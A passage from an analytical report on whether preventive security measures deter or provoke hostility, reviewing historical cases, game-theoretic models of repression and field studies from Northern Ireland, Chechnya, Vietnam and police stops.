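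*Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) recounts that German generals made a similar argument about France in 1875. France had recovered quickly from its defeat by Germany four years before and was enlarging its army. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, expected a French war of revenge by 1877. He estimated that 100,000 more Germans would die in that war than if Germany attacked at once. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also feared French intentions and did not question the generals' confidence that they would win, but he refused to attack. He refused again in 1887, when the generals wanted to strike Russia.

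One of his reasons was that incapacitation is temporary. He warned in 1888 that even a successful war against Russia would leave Germany between two defeated powers, with the Russians full of hatred and wanting revenge. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, made the same objection to bombing Iran's nuclear sites. He thought an attack would delay the programme by a year or two at most and would "guarantee that the Iranians will develop nuclear weapons". Police face a similar problem when they release a detainee.

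The main reply to the argument is Bismarck's other reason, that a preventive attack does not incapacitate onlookers. In the spring of 1875, European newspapers and diplomats were discussing a possible German attack. Although Germany had not yet attacked anyone, Queen Victoria compared Bismarck to Napoleon, whom Europe had united to put down. Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, told his foreign secretary to explore an alliance with Russia, and perhaps with Austria and Italy, to contain Germany.

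The same thing can happen around a single suspect. Locking up the man in the example reduced the estimated danger by 4.4 deaths. Suppose he has 100 friends and relatives, each of whom could also kill 50 people. If detaining him raises the chance that each of them means harm by only a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 5 deaths to the estimate, which more than cancels the reduction. If the man was harmless, detaining him removes no danger, and his family may be even angrier.

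Supporters of the deterrence view can answer that harsh treatment frightens some onlookers out of acting, and some field studies find that force reduced attacks. Bismarck's forecast also went untested, because Germany did not attack in either crisis. France and Russia still became allies by 1894 and fought Germany in 1914, so his restraint did not prevent the war his generals feared. But his successors had let his treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and they may have lost what his restraint had gained.

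### If anger bought exemption

According to the incentives argument, a designator who backs down whenever people are angry encourages them to be angry, or to pretend to be. Suppose a police force stops searching the cars of drivers who complain of harassment. Every smuggler then has a reason to complain. Honest drivers have less to gain from complaining, so the searches would fall increasingly on polite people with nothing to hide.

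People do feign hostility when it benefits them, as the director of the Tule Lake camp believed his inmates were doing. The inmates wanted to stay under suspicion and had learned which behaviour the authorities rewarded.

What people learn from a concession depends on the reason for it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than giving in to a legitimate one. A police force that apologises for searching the wrong house teaches smugglers little, since they could get the same apology only by being innocent. The handout adds that strong states are more likely than weak ones to think their threats won the concession. By that reasoning, the force takes less risk in conceding to a lone complainant than to an armed gang.

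Supporters of the spiral view can also say that they want those who designate threats to provoke fewer people, which would not reward anger. If a police force demands better evidence before any search, for example, calm and angry drivers benefit equally.

This reply works best before anyone is angry. If the force raises its standard of evidence the week after a riot, some residents will conclude that rioting works, even if the old standard was wrong all along. A designator who has already provoked people may therefore encourage more rioting by stopping. That is a reason to set fair rules early and to correct mistakes through routine appeals. The incentives argument does not show that the rioters were hostile before the searches began, so it can be correct even where the spiral view explains how the anger started.

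### When one attack is too many

The last argument is that if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, a designator might accept a great deal of resentment to prevent it. Bostrom (2019) develops the most extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

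The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

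- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. Even certain punishment would not deter them, so his argument, like the case of Hitler, supports the claim that the hostility was already there but does not support deterrence. States would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it finds. At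 $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

Without such a system, states might jail anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The imaginary screening test flags 111 harmless people for each planner, which is almost the same ratio. Bostrom also mentions milder measures, such as denying dangerous materials to people who are only weakly suspected, or making only people on a list wear the tags.

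Astronomer Milan Ćirković raises the spiral view's objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He warns of a "vicious circle" in which growing surveillance creates a creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and enlarges the residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković offers no data on how many people surveillance radicalises.

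Some arithmetic shows how large the effect would need to be. Bostrom argues that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is between 1 and 1,000,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). The chance that N attackers are enough is then log₁₀(N) / 6.

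| Attackers who get through | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (about one person in a million worldwide) | 65% |
| 4,000 (half as many) | 60% |
| 16,000 (twice as many) | 70% |
| 80 (the police stop 99% of 8,000) | 32% |
| 160 (the police stop 99% of 16,000) | 37% |

On these assumptions, a system that stopped 99% of attackers would be worth having unless it multiplied their number a hundredfold or more. A system that stopped only half of them would lose its benefit if it doubled their number. The stakes argument therefore depends on a very high rate of interception, which Bostrom assumes and no police force has achieved. High stakes alone do not justify such a system, because each new enemy could also cause a catastrophe.

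Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the surveillance would do more good than harm overall. The surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A state that built the system but left it switched off would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that better policing could in theory leave civilisation more vulnerable, and suggests that it might be prudent to start with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

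He also limits the argument to disasters far larger than those that police and security agencies usually try to prevent. By the standards of his paper, even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were "insignificantly small-scale". An argument based on the risk of losing civilisation therefore cannot justify jailing a hundred innocent people to stop one ordinary bomber.

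## The conditional view: the same measure can deter or provoke

Supporters of the conditional view try to predict when a measure will restrain people and when it will provoke them. Their most precise attempts use game theory, a method for working out what people with given aims would choose if each considered what the others were likely to do. A game-theoretic model can show which circumstances matter and why, but not how real people behave.

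### Dissidents who can protect themselves

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2019), in *Preemptive Repression*, modelled a government that tries to stop a protest before it begins.

1. A small group of dissidents can trigger a protest, but only if every one of them takes part.
2. Security forces check the dissidents at random. If they catch one preparing for the protest, she cannot take part.
3. Each dissident can pay for countermeasures, such as a safe house, that make the checks useless against her.
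4. The government decides how many checks to carry out.

They found that the effect of extra checks depends on how much the dissidents would gain from the protest. If the benefit is large, more checks make them less inclined to take countermeasures, and a protest becomes less likely. If the benefit is small, more checks make them more inclined to do so, and the checks backfire. This is surprising because the people with the most to gain would seem the hardest to deter.

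A simplified example shows one way this can happen. Suppose three dissidents can each protect themselves with a countermeasure that costs 1. Each dissident multiplies the amount by which protecting herself would raise the probability of the protest by what the protest is worth to her. She uses the countermeasure if the result is more than 1.

| Benefit of the protest | Chance of a check | Value of protection if the other two have it | Value if neither has it | Result |
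|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 2.6 | All three pay, and the protest is certain |
| 20 | 80% | 16.0 | 0.6 | Either all pay or nobody does |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Nobody pays, and the chance of a protest is 51% |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.1 | Either all pay or nobody does |

When the benefit is 20 and checks are rare, each dissident should protect herself whatever the others do. When checks are frequent, protecting herself is a waste unless the others do the same, because the police will almost certainly catch one of them if they don't. The group may still hold together, but it can now collapse because its members do not trust each other to take protection. If it collapses, the chance of a protest falls below 1%.

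When the benefit is 3 and checks are rare, countermeasures are not worth taking, even for a dissident whose friends have taken them. When checks are frequent, a dissident without protection would almost certainly ruin the protest, so she will take countermeasures if she expects the others to. Extra checks therefore give strongly motivated dissidents a reason to give up, but weakly motivated ones a reason to organise properly.

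In this model, a measure can backfire without making anyone angry or more eager to protest. The dissidents were already hostile, and the checks only make them harder to stop. A designator that treats safe houses as a sign of danger would still raise its estimate of the threat.

According to De Jaegher and Hoyer, short-sighted and far-sighted governments both avoid the backfiring effect by keeping checks low, which they call a "velvet-glove strategy". Only a far-sighted government can exploit the deterrent effect, by keeping checks high (an "iron-fist strategy"). The example suggests why. When the benefit is 3, the government can check each dissident with a probability of up to one in three before protection is worth buying, and checks at that level cut the chance of a protest to 30%. When the benefit is 20, dissidents start buying protection at a probability of about 5%, so light checks leave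 the chance of a protest at about 86%. Heavy checks could reduce it much further, but at first they would catch nobody, because all the dissidents are already protected. A government that cares only about this month would see no return and stop, while one that expects to rule for years can continue until the dissidents lose confidence in one another.

Much of this depends on the assumption that a protest fails if one person is missing. De Jaegher (2025), in *Whom to Repress*, varied that assumption by changing how far each dissident's contribution depends on the others'. In the model, a regime chooses which dissidents to target with a fixed budget for making dissent harder. If contributions hardly depend on each other, it should even out the dissidents' strengths by targeting those who stand out, the "tall poppies". If they depend on each other moderately, it should concentrate on the most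 able people, especially when abilities differ widely. If they depend on each other heavily, it should spend the whole budget on the least motivated dissidents, presumably because the protest fails when one of them drops out.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the view that repression works best on the most hostile people. The least motivated dissidents are the closest to being harmless, and the model treats repression only as a harm to them. If harsh treatment also gave them a stronger motive, as the spiral view predicts, the regime could be targeting the people it was most likely to turn into enemies.

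The effect of repression can also depend on what people hope to gain from resisting. In *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr compared rebels who want material rewards, such as land, with rebels who want psychological ones, such as pride in having taken part. Successful rebels must divide material rewards among themselves. Repression that frightens some people away leaves a larger share for the rest, so it reduces participation less than it would among rebels who want psychological rewards.

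### Whether staying out keeps people safe

Unlike dissidents, most people whom preventive action reaches have not chosen a side. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that selective violence, which punishes individuals for what they did, deters people because they can avoid it by not helping the enemy. Indiscriminate violence, which falls on people because of the group or place they belong to, in his view removes this incentive because staying out no longer keeps them safe.

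Suppose an army arrests 30% of the villagers who help rebels and 2% of those who do not. Staying out lowers a villager's risk of arrest by 28 percentage points. If the army instead arrests 20% of villagers whether or not they help the rebels, staying out no longer makes her safer. If the rebels can then hide their members so well that the army arrests only 10% of them, she is safer if she joins, even if she dislikes the rebels and feels no anger towards the army.

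Kalyvas explained that armies use indiscriminate violence anyway because selective violence requires names, which local people seldom provide unless they expect the army to protect them from revenge. An army with little control over an area therefore does not know whom to punish and tends to punish whole villages. He allowed that indiscriminate violence can work if the rebels are too weak to protect anyone.

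Most preventive action fits poorly in the selective category, even when it targets named individuals. If the police flag a man because of his surname or his cousin's phone calls, he cannot avoid their next visit by behaving well, because he was already behaving well. Nearly everyone the imaginary screening test flagged was harmless, and arrests based on it would look much like random arrests to them and their neighbours. Preventive action is closer to selective violence when it responds to something a person chose to do, such as buying detonators.

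In *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, a JOP Blog summary of a *Journal of Politics* article, Jessica Sun agrees with part of this argument. In her model, targeted repression deters people from visibly opposing an autocrat because it makes doing so riskier. The direct risk from indiscriminate repression doesn't affect their choice, since they face it whether they oppose him or not. But she argues that indiscriminate repression can still deter people indirectly, by making those it misses better off. If the government detains a businessman for no reason, it may give his land or contracts to somebody else. The people who benefit may hate the repression, but they now earn more from ordinary life, so they are less likely to give it up for politics.

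Sun argues that the two kinds of repression can reinforce each other. She expects civilians to face the greatest risk from autocrats who lack the money to buy support and whose intelligence services can easily identify opponents.

Sun and Kalyvas may both be right, because they describe different situations. Sun describes civilians facing an opposition that has not yet mobilised, while Kalyvas describes civilians facing an armed group that can shelter or punish them. Sun's mechanism also requires somebody to receive what the victims lose. When police stop and search a whole district, the residents receive nothing that would offset their resentment.

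The amount of force may matter as well as how it is targeted. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that repression increases opposition at low and moderate levels and reduces it at extreme ones. Past a threshold of violence, he argues, the opposition can no longer recruit and the rebellion collapses, even if the government is killing more innocent people. He supports this with data from Chechnya and from conflicts in 71 countries, though this kind of evidence needs separate examination. If he is right, a designator who responds to each failure with slightly more force will spend a long time in the range where force increases opposition.

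### When neither side wants a fight

States may provoke each other without meaning to punish anyone. Jervis proposed two conditions that determine how severe the security dilemma is.

The first is whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If they can, a state can build defences without alarming its neighbours. A border fort, unlike a tank division, cannot be used to invade. A similar contrast in policing is between putting a stronger lock on a chemical store, which threatens only people who plan to break in, and raiding the homes of people who might.

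Jervis's second condition is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, so an arms race tends to settle down. The second is whether it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. If striking first is better, the two sides are in the same position as Schelling's armed householder and burglar.

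Jervis applied the second question to policing too. A policeman in a dark alley faces a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon, and whoever hesitates may die. Jervis thought racism might play a part in such encounters, but that the security dilemma could account for many shootings of innocent people.

He also argued that actors who can survive being cheated or attacked can more safely trust others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had powerful neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so its leaders claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. Like Austria's leaders, the police in Biggs's example think waiting is too risky, so they charge the crowd.

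In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), Acemoglu and Wolitzky combine several of these conditions in one formula. Each side may be "normal", meaning that it prefers peace if the other is peaceful, or "bad", meaning that it attacks whatever the other does. Let peace be worth 1 to a normal side and mutual conflict 0. Let *g* be what it gets by attacking a peaceful opponent, and *l* what it loses if the opponent attacks while it is being peaceful. If both sides must choose at once, normal sides can keep the peace only if neither thinks the chance that the other is bad is higher than

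(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 1, the limit is one in three. If an unexpected attack does four times as much harm, so that *l* is 4, the limit falls to 11%. Even if only one side's mistrust is above the limit, that side will attack, and the other will attack too because it can foresee this.

Peace is often easier to achieve if one side moves first and the other can see what it does. With the same numbers (*g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1), suppose the second side mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one 10% of the time. The first side can then risk a peaceful move even if it thinks there is a 44% chance that the other is bad, compared with 33% if both sides chose at the same time. The advantage of moving in turn shrinks as mistakes become more common, and in this example it disappears when the second side misreads a quarter of peaceful moves.

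In his spiral model, Jervis attributed much of the hostility between states to faulty reasoning. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked whether states that reason perfectly would still fall into a spiral of hostility. In Kydd's model of an arms race, a state may be greedy or may want only security, and it may be trusting or fearful. Neither state knows the other's aims or what the other believes about its own. Kydd found that even when both states are rational, a build-up by one gives the other good reason to be more afraid.

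Suppose that of 100 possible states, 30 are greedy, 42 want security but are fearful, and 28 want security and are trusting. The greedy and fearful states build weapons, and the trusting ones do not. Before seeing whether a state builds, an observer should put the chance that it is greedy at 30%. If it builds, the chance rises to 30 in 72, or about 42%. The observer is right to become more suspicious, although most of the states that build only want to be safe. A fearful state may build weapons even if it knows they will raise suspicion, because it is too worried about being attacked to go without them.

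By the same logic, a state that does not build in this example shows that it is not greedy. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. Their restraint must involve some military sacrifice to be convincing, because a greedy state would also make a concession with no military value. But a concession that is too large would leave the state exposed if the other turned out to be an aggressor.

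Kydd's calculation gives much less support to a police officer who grows suspicious of people for avoiding him. Suppose one resident in 10,000 is planning violence, and all the planners and 30% of harmless residents avoid the police. Avoidance then raises the chance that someone is a planner from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000, so an officer who becomes convinced that a resident is dangerous because she avoids him is mistaken. Rational suspicion can grow quickly between states because they often have serious doubts about each other to begin with.

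Kydd later argued that wars between states that want only security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this. They show that when the two sides interact repeatedly, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even if misreadings become extremely rare.

### How to recognise a backlash

All these models start from known aims, but a researcher usually sees only that a government cracked down and unrest then grew. In an unfinished draft, *Backlash*, Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025) try to work out what this pattern can prove. They reviewed 91 articles on responses to repression and sorted the explanations into three mechanisms.

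Repression outrages the people who suffer or witness it, but someone can be furious and still stay at home. She will join a protest only if taking part relieves her anger or gives her a way to act on it.

Some repression helps activists recruit and plan. Prisoners can form networks, and exiles may find it easier to raise money and reach supporters. Bystanders then join because they expect the activists to do more. Repression can also make organising harder, for example when a government kills the leader who held a movement together.

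People learn from a crackdown how strong the government is, or what it is willing to do. Ritter, Sun and Tyson's 2024 draft of *Backlash* includes a model in which heavy repression suggests weakness, because a strong government would have needed less force to get the same result. People may also conclude from a crackdown that the government is more determined than they thought, and stay at home.

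Their test for a real backlash is whether the repression drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose 1,000 people protest before a crackdown and 1,500 protest after it. If 1,400 would have come anyway because the movement was already growing, the crackdown added 100. If 2,000 would have come, it deterred 500, even though the crowd grew. Biggs uses a version of the same test when he asks whether a crowd would have gone home if the police had held off.

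Passing this test does not reveal the mechanism. Angry bystanders encourage activists to work harder, and active organisers attract more bystanders, so a larger crowd could result from either bystanders' anger or activists' effort. Ritter and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot attribute the rise to a single mechanism without holding constant how hard the activists work and how much the government represses afterwards. This is rarely possible outside an experiment. A designator who does not know the mechanism may choose the wrong remedy. For example, politer officers might reduce anger but would do little about networks that prisoners had formed in jail.

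The review's findings are mixed. Of the 58 articles about acts of dissent, about 60% reported that repression increased dissent, and 26% identified conditions in which it deterred dissent. The reviewers found articles partly by searching for the words "backlash" and "backfire", so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often repression backfires.

Ritter and colleagues also point out a weakness that affects the conditional view as a whole. If a theory predicts that repression will provoke people only when activists have a moderate amount of outside funding, but nobody can say what counts as moderate, almost any result would fit the theory. Zhukov's threshold has this problem, since the level of violence needed to reach it appears from the data to vary between conflicts. A government that had just made a rebellion worse could always claim that it had not yet used enough force.

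A conditional prediction is therefore most useful to a designator who can check the condition before acting. The last column of the table below gives a rough judgement of how easy each condition would be to check.

| Condition | Preventive action deters, or peace holds, when | It provokes or backfires when | Can the designator check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of protest (De Jaegher and Hoyer) | The benefit is large and the government keeps checks high | The benefit is small and checks are frequent | Hardly, since dissidents hide their aims |
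| Who suffers (Kalyvas) | It punishes individuals for what they did | It falls on a group or place, and a rival offers protection | Mostly |
| Effect on people it misses (Sun) | Their ordinary lives become more rewarding | No provocation predicted | Partly |
| Amount of violence (Zhukov) | Violence is extreme | Violence is low or moderate | No, because the threshold varies |
| Type of measure (Jervis) | Others can see that it is defensive | Defence and attack look the same | Mostly |
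| Military advantage (Jervis) | Defence has the advantage | Whoever strikes first gains | Partly, though experts can misjudge it |
| Mistrust (Acemoglu and Wolitzky) | Both sides are below the limit (peace is possible, not certain) | Either side is above the limit | Only its own mistrust |
| Costly restraint (Kydd) | A state can afford to hold back and show that it means no harm | A fearful state builds and looks greedy | Partly |
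| Anger (Ritter and colleagues) | People see no use in acting on their anger | Protest gives them a way to act on it | Hardly |
| Organisation (Ritter and colleagues) | It breaks up networks that people need in order to act | It creates networks or brings activists more support | Partly |
| Learning (Ritter and colleagues) | People conclude that the government will repress them again | People conclude that it is weak or breaks its own laws | Hardly |

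## What field studies show about backlash

Field researchers test whether preventive action raises or lowers later hostility by looking for people or places that escaped it for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous they were. They need such cases because governments do not choose at random whom they arrest or bomb. For a long time, few researchers attempted these tests. Gary LaFree, an American criminologist, told Claims Journal (2006) that researchers had produced about 20,000 studies of terrorism since 11 September 2001, and that only seven had tried to test whether governments' strategies worked.

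### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined attacks by Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992. Republicans wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland, and their main armed group was the Provisional IRA.

The researchers used a Cox proportional hazard model, which analyzes the time between attacks. The hazard is the chance that an attack happens now, given how long it has been since the last one. A hazard ratio is the hazard with a measure in place divided by the hazard without it. If the ratio is 1.5, attacks come 1.5 times as often, and an average gap of six days shrinks to four. If it is 0.5, the six-day gap grows to twelve.

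| Measure | What the authorities did | Risk of new attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Falls Road curfew, 1970 | Soldiers sealed off a Catholic district of Belfast and searched it for weapons | No clear change |
| Internment, 1971–75 | The government held nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Higher |
| Operation Motorman, 1972 | Troops retook districts that the IRA had closed to them | Lower |
| Criminalisation and "Ulsterisation", mid-1970s | Prisons treated new paramilitary inmates as ordinary criminals, and local police took over most security work | Higher |
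| Loughgall, 1987 | Soldiers ambushed and killed eight IRA men who were attacking a police station | No clear change |
| Gibraltar, 1988 | Soldiers shot dead three unarmed IRA members | Higher |

LaFree and colleagues concluded that their results mostly supported the backlash hypothesis. The only measure that seemed to work as a deterrent was Operation Motorman, which the Crime and Justice Research Alliance describes as a surge of over 30,000 troops.

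Internment comes closest to the loop this report describes, because it was preventive by design. On 9 August 1971 soldiers arrested about 340 people, using lists that were often out of date, and released roughly a third of them within two days. They arrested no loyalist paramilitaries, although loyalists had also killed people. According to Irish Echo's *Internment and its calamitous fallout*, 31 people died in the seven months before internment, about one a week. Another 35 died by the end of August, more than ten a week, and 495 died in 1972.

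Deaths are a poor measure of the hostility the operation provoked, though, because the operation itself caused some of them. Ten civilians died in the Ballymurphy district of Belfast in the operation's first three days. In 2021 a coroner found that all ten had been innocent and that soldiers had shot nine of them. LaFree and his colleagues avoided this problem by counting only republican attacks.

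The effects of British measures against the IRA are hard to isolate because each measure happened only once, so researchers had no Northern Ireland without internment for comparison. The government introduced internment because bombings were already increasing, so some of the later attacks would have happened anyway. In January 1972, soldiers killed 13 people at a march against internment in Derry, and many young men joined the IRA as a result. Those recruits could be counted as an effect of internment or of the shootings, and statistical analysis cannot show which is right. The effect of the Gibraltar killings is similarly hard to isolate, because a loyalist gunman killed three mourners at the funerals ten days later.

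The same kind of doubt applies to Motorman's success. The operation began ten days after the IRA set off about 20 bombs in Belfast in one afternoon, during the most violent year of the conflict. Attacks tend to fall after such a peak whatever the government does. But Motorman also took away streets where the IRA had been able to store explosives and move freely, which would have made attacks harder even if it made nobody less hostile.

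*Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, a thesis on the same six measures, covered 3,328 attacks by all the Northern Irish groups. In five of the six cases, at least one group became more active. This result is weaker than it sounds, because checking more groups makes it more likely that at least one will be growing more active anyway.

Internment had gone better before 1971. Governments on both sides of the Irish border interned IRA members during the group's campaign of 1956 to 1962, and the campaign collapsed. *Tackling the terrorists*, an archival study, asks whether internment in 1971 was bound to fail or was only badly carried out. In 1971 the Irish government refused to take part, the lists of suspects were worse, and the IRA had far more support among Catholics in the north. Any of these differences could explain the worse result. The comparison still counts against the idea that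 detention without trial always makes enemies faster than it removes them.

### Shelling in Chechnya

In its second war in Chechnya, the Russian army practised "harassment and interdiction", which Siroky and Dzutsati describe as barrages on random days, at random intervals and for varying lengths of time, with no evidence that an enemy was moving. If the timing and targets really were random, the shelled villages had been no more hostile beforehand than the spared ones, which gave researchers an unusual opportunity to compare the two.

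Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, used this shelling to test the common belief that indiscriminate violence drives people towards the rebels. He paired each shelled village with a similar village the army had not shelled and compared how the number of insurgent attacks changed in each, a method called difference-in-differences. If attacks fell from 10 to 6 in a shelled village and from 10 to 8 in its partner over the same months, researchers would attribute a fall of two to the shelling, because the other two would have happened anyway.

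Attacks from shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the unshelled villages they were paired with. Lyall also found that deadlier or more destructive shelling was either associated with fewer attacks or made no clear difference.

A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, found it hard to believe that an army's pattern of harassing fire was truly random. Part of Lyall's answer, quoted in Good Authority's *Hangover treatments*, was that drunk soldiers were responsible for 29% of the shelling at Khankala, Russia's main base in Chechnya. A drunk gunner may well pick a village without thinking about its politics, but this doesn't explain the rest of the shelling, and pairing villages helps only with differences that the researcher can measure.

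Lyall's outcome measure also has limits, because he counted only attacks near the villages in the months just after the shelling. A man who lost his brother to a shell might wait a year to fight, or fight in another valley so that the army would not punish his own village again. Fieldwork in Chechen villages from 2001 to 2005 drew attention to this kind of delayed or relocated retaliation, and to the difference between random shelling and violence that soldiers used to punish a village. In the working version of *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall also looked at the shelled villages' home districts, which should capture attacks by a rebel who moved nearby but would miss attacks by one who moved further away or waited longer.

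### Bombing in Vietnam

Two studies of American bombing in Vietnam found the opposite. Both used the Hamlet Evaluation System, a set of regular reports in which American advisers graded each hamlet's security.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that control of hamlets the Americans bombed in 1969 moved towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Pilots bombed places where the insurgents were already strong, which could have skewed the result. The researchers therefore took account of who had controlled each hamlet beforehand, matched bombed hamlets with similar ones and tried several other statistical methods. They found the same result each time. American planners may still have known something about the hamlets that was missing from the advisers' reports the study used.

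Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, dealt with this by comparing hamlets whose security scores fell just on either side of a rounding threshold. A computer combined the advisers' answers to 169 questions into a score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a letter grade. Planners used the grade to choose targets and did not see the score. A hamlet that scored 3.49 was practically identical to one that scored 3.51, but it received the worse grade and, on average, more bombs. The comparison is therefore close to an experiment.

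The extra bombing increased the Viet Cong's military and political activity. Going from no bombing to an average amount made a hamlet over 20 percentage points more likely to have an active guerrilla squad. Bombing also weakened local government and reduced involvement in non-communist civic groups.

Dell and Querubin also compared the two sides of a boundary between military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other put more effort into winning people over. Insurgents attacked more on the army's side, and residents there had worse opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This evidence is less secure than the rounding result, because the two sides of a boundary can differ in ways other than who patrols them. The rounding result is also limited, because it applies only to hamlets near a threshold and many of the outcomes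 come from the same advisers whose answers produced the grades.

### Why good designs gave opposite answers

Lyall and the Vietnam researchers may all be right about the places they studied, because they measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, Kocher and his colleagues measured control, and Dell and Querubin measured several kinds of insurgent activity, including nonviolent political work. Attacks can fall because insurgents have given up, or because they have taken over a village completely and have nobody left there to attack. The second explanation is unlikely for Lyall's villages, since the Chechen insurgency was declining in those years.

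Residents' options also differed. In Vietnam, the Viet Cong ran a shadow government in many districts and had the backing of a regular army. A farmer whose hamlet had been bombed could join an organisation that seemed able to protect her or take revenge. The Chechen rebels were losing ground and could offer much less. This difference fits Kalyvas's claim that indiscriminate violence can work when rebels are too weak to protect anyone, but the explanation was proposed after the outcomes were known. Comparing two wars cannot test it, because they also differed in terrain, religion, weapons and other ways.

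Zhukov's threshold, above which repression suppresses opposition instead of increasing it, might also reconcile the studies. His evidence from Chechnya and 71 countries shows that opposition tends to be lower where violence is extreme. It cannot easily show that the violence is the reason, because governments capable of extreme violence tend to be strong in other ways, and because people flee places under heavy attack, leaving fewer residents to rebel. Vietnam is also a difficult case for him. The United States dropped far more bombs on Indochina than it did in all of the Second World War, yet the bombing still strengthened the insurgents, on average, in the hamlets near Dell and Querubin's cutoffs. Few governments will ever reach Zhukov's threshold if that much violence fell short of it.

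### Police stops

Police stop pedestrians to try to prevent crime, and most of the people stopped have done nothing that would justify an arrest. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) reviews 40 studies of this tactic, 33 of them American. It notes that New York's recorded stops rose from about 161,000 in 2003 to 685,000 in 2011. Officers there often found drugs or weapons in fewer than 3% of stops and made an arrest in fewer than 7%.

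The review contains evidence for and against both the spiral and the deterrence views. Crime fell by 13% in areas where police made more stops, compared with areas where they did not. It also fell by 7% in nearby streets, so offenders had not simply moved there. But people who had been stopped reported about 15% more offending than people who had not. They also had a worse opinion of the police and worse mental and physical health.

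These results are compatible. Suppose a district has 1,000 crimes a year, 200 of them committed by 500 young men whom the police are about to stop. After the stops begin, the 500 men commit 15% more, or 230. Everyone else sees more officers on the street and commits 640 crimes instead of 800. The total falls 13%, to 870, so a police chief who looks only at the total will not see the 30 extra crimes that the stops caused.

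It is much harder to establish whether the stops caused that extra offending. The people officers stop may already be offending more, or be about to. Petersen and colleagues found that in studies of individuals, it was often unclear whether the stop or the offending had come first. Their evidence on areas also has gaps and includes only one randomised trial.

Del Toro and colleagues (2019), in *The Criminogenic and Psychological Effects of Police Stops on Adolescent Black and Latino Boys*, tried to establish which came first, police stops or offending. They surveyed 645 boys in the ninth and tenth grades four times, six months apart, and asked each time about police stops and the boys' own offending. Boys who had been stopped reported more offending 6, 12 and 18 months later than other boys with the same record of earlier offending. Earlier offending did not predict who would be stopped,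 though one would expect it to if officers were picking out the worst-behaved boys. The stops seemed to increase offending partly by causing psychological distress.

This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't rule out selection. Some boys may have started to behave worse shortly before officers stopped them, and their earlier records would not show the change. The boys also reported their own stops and offending, and a boy willing to admit one may be more willing to admit the other.

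Researchers can remove some of the differences between people by comparing siblings. In *Police Contact Predicts Differences within Siblings' Life-Course Outcomes*, Del Toro and Roman (2023) used two long-running American surveys, with 3,930 and 3,241 siblings. Young people the police had stopped finished fewer years of school than siblings the police had not stopped. Those who had been arrested finished fewer years and earned less. The differences were clearest among Black siblings.

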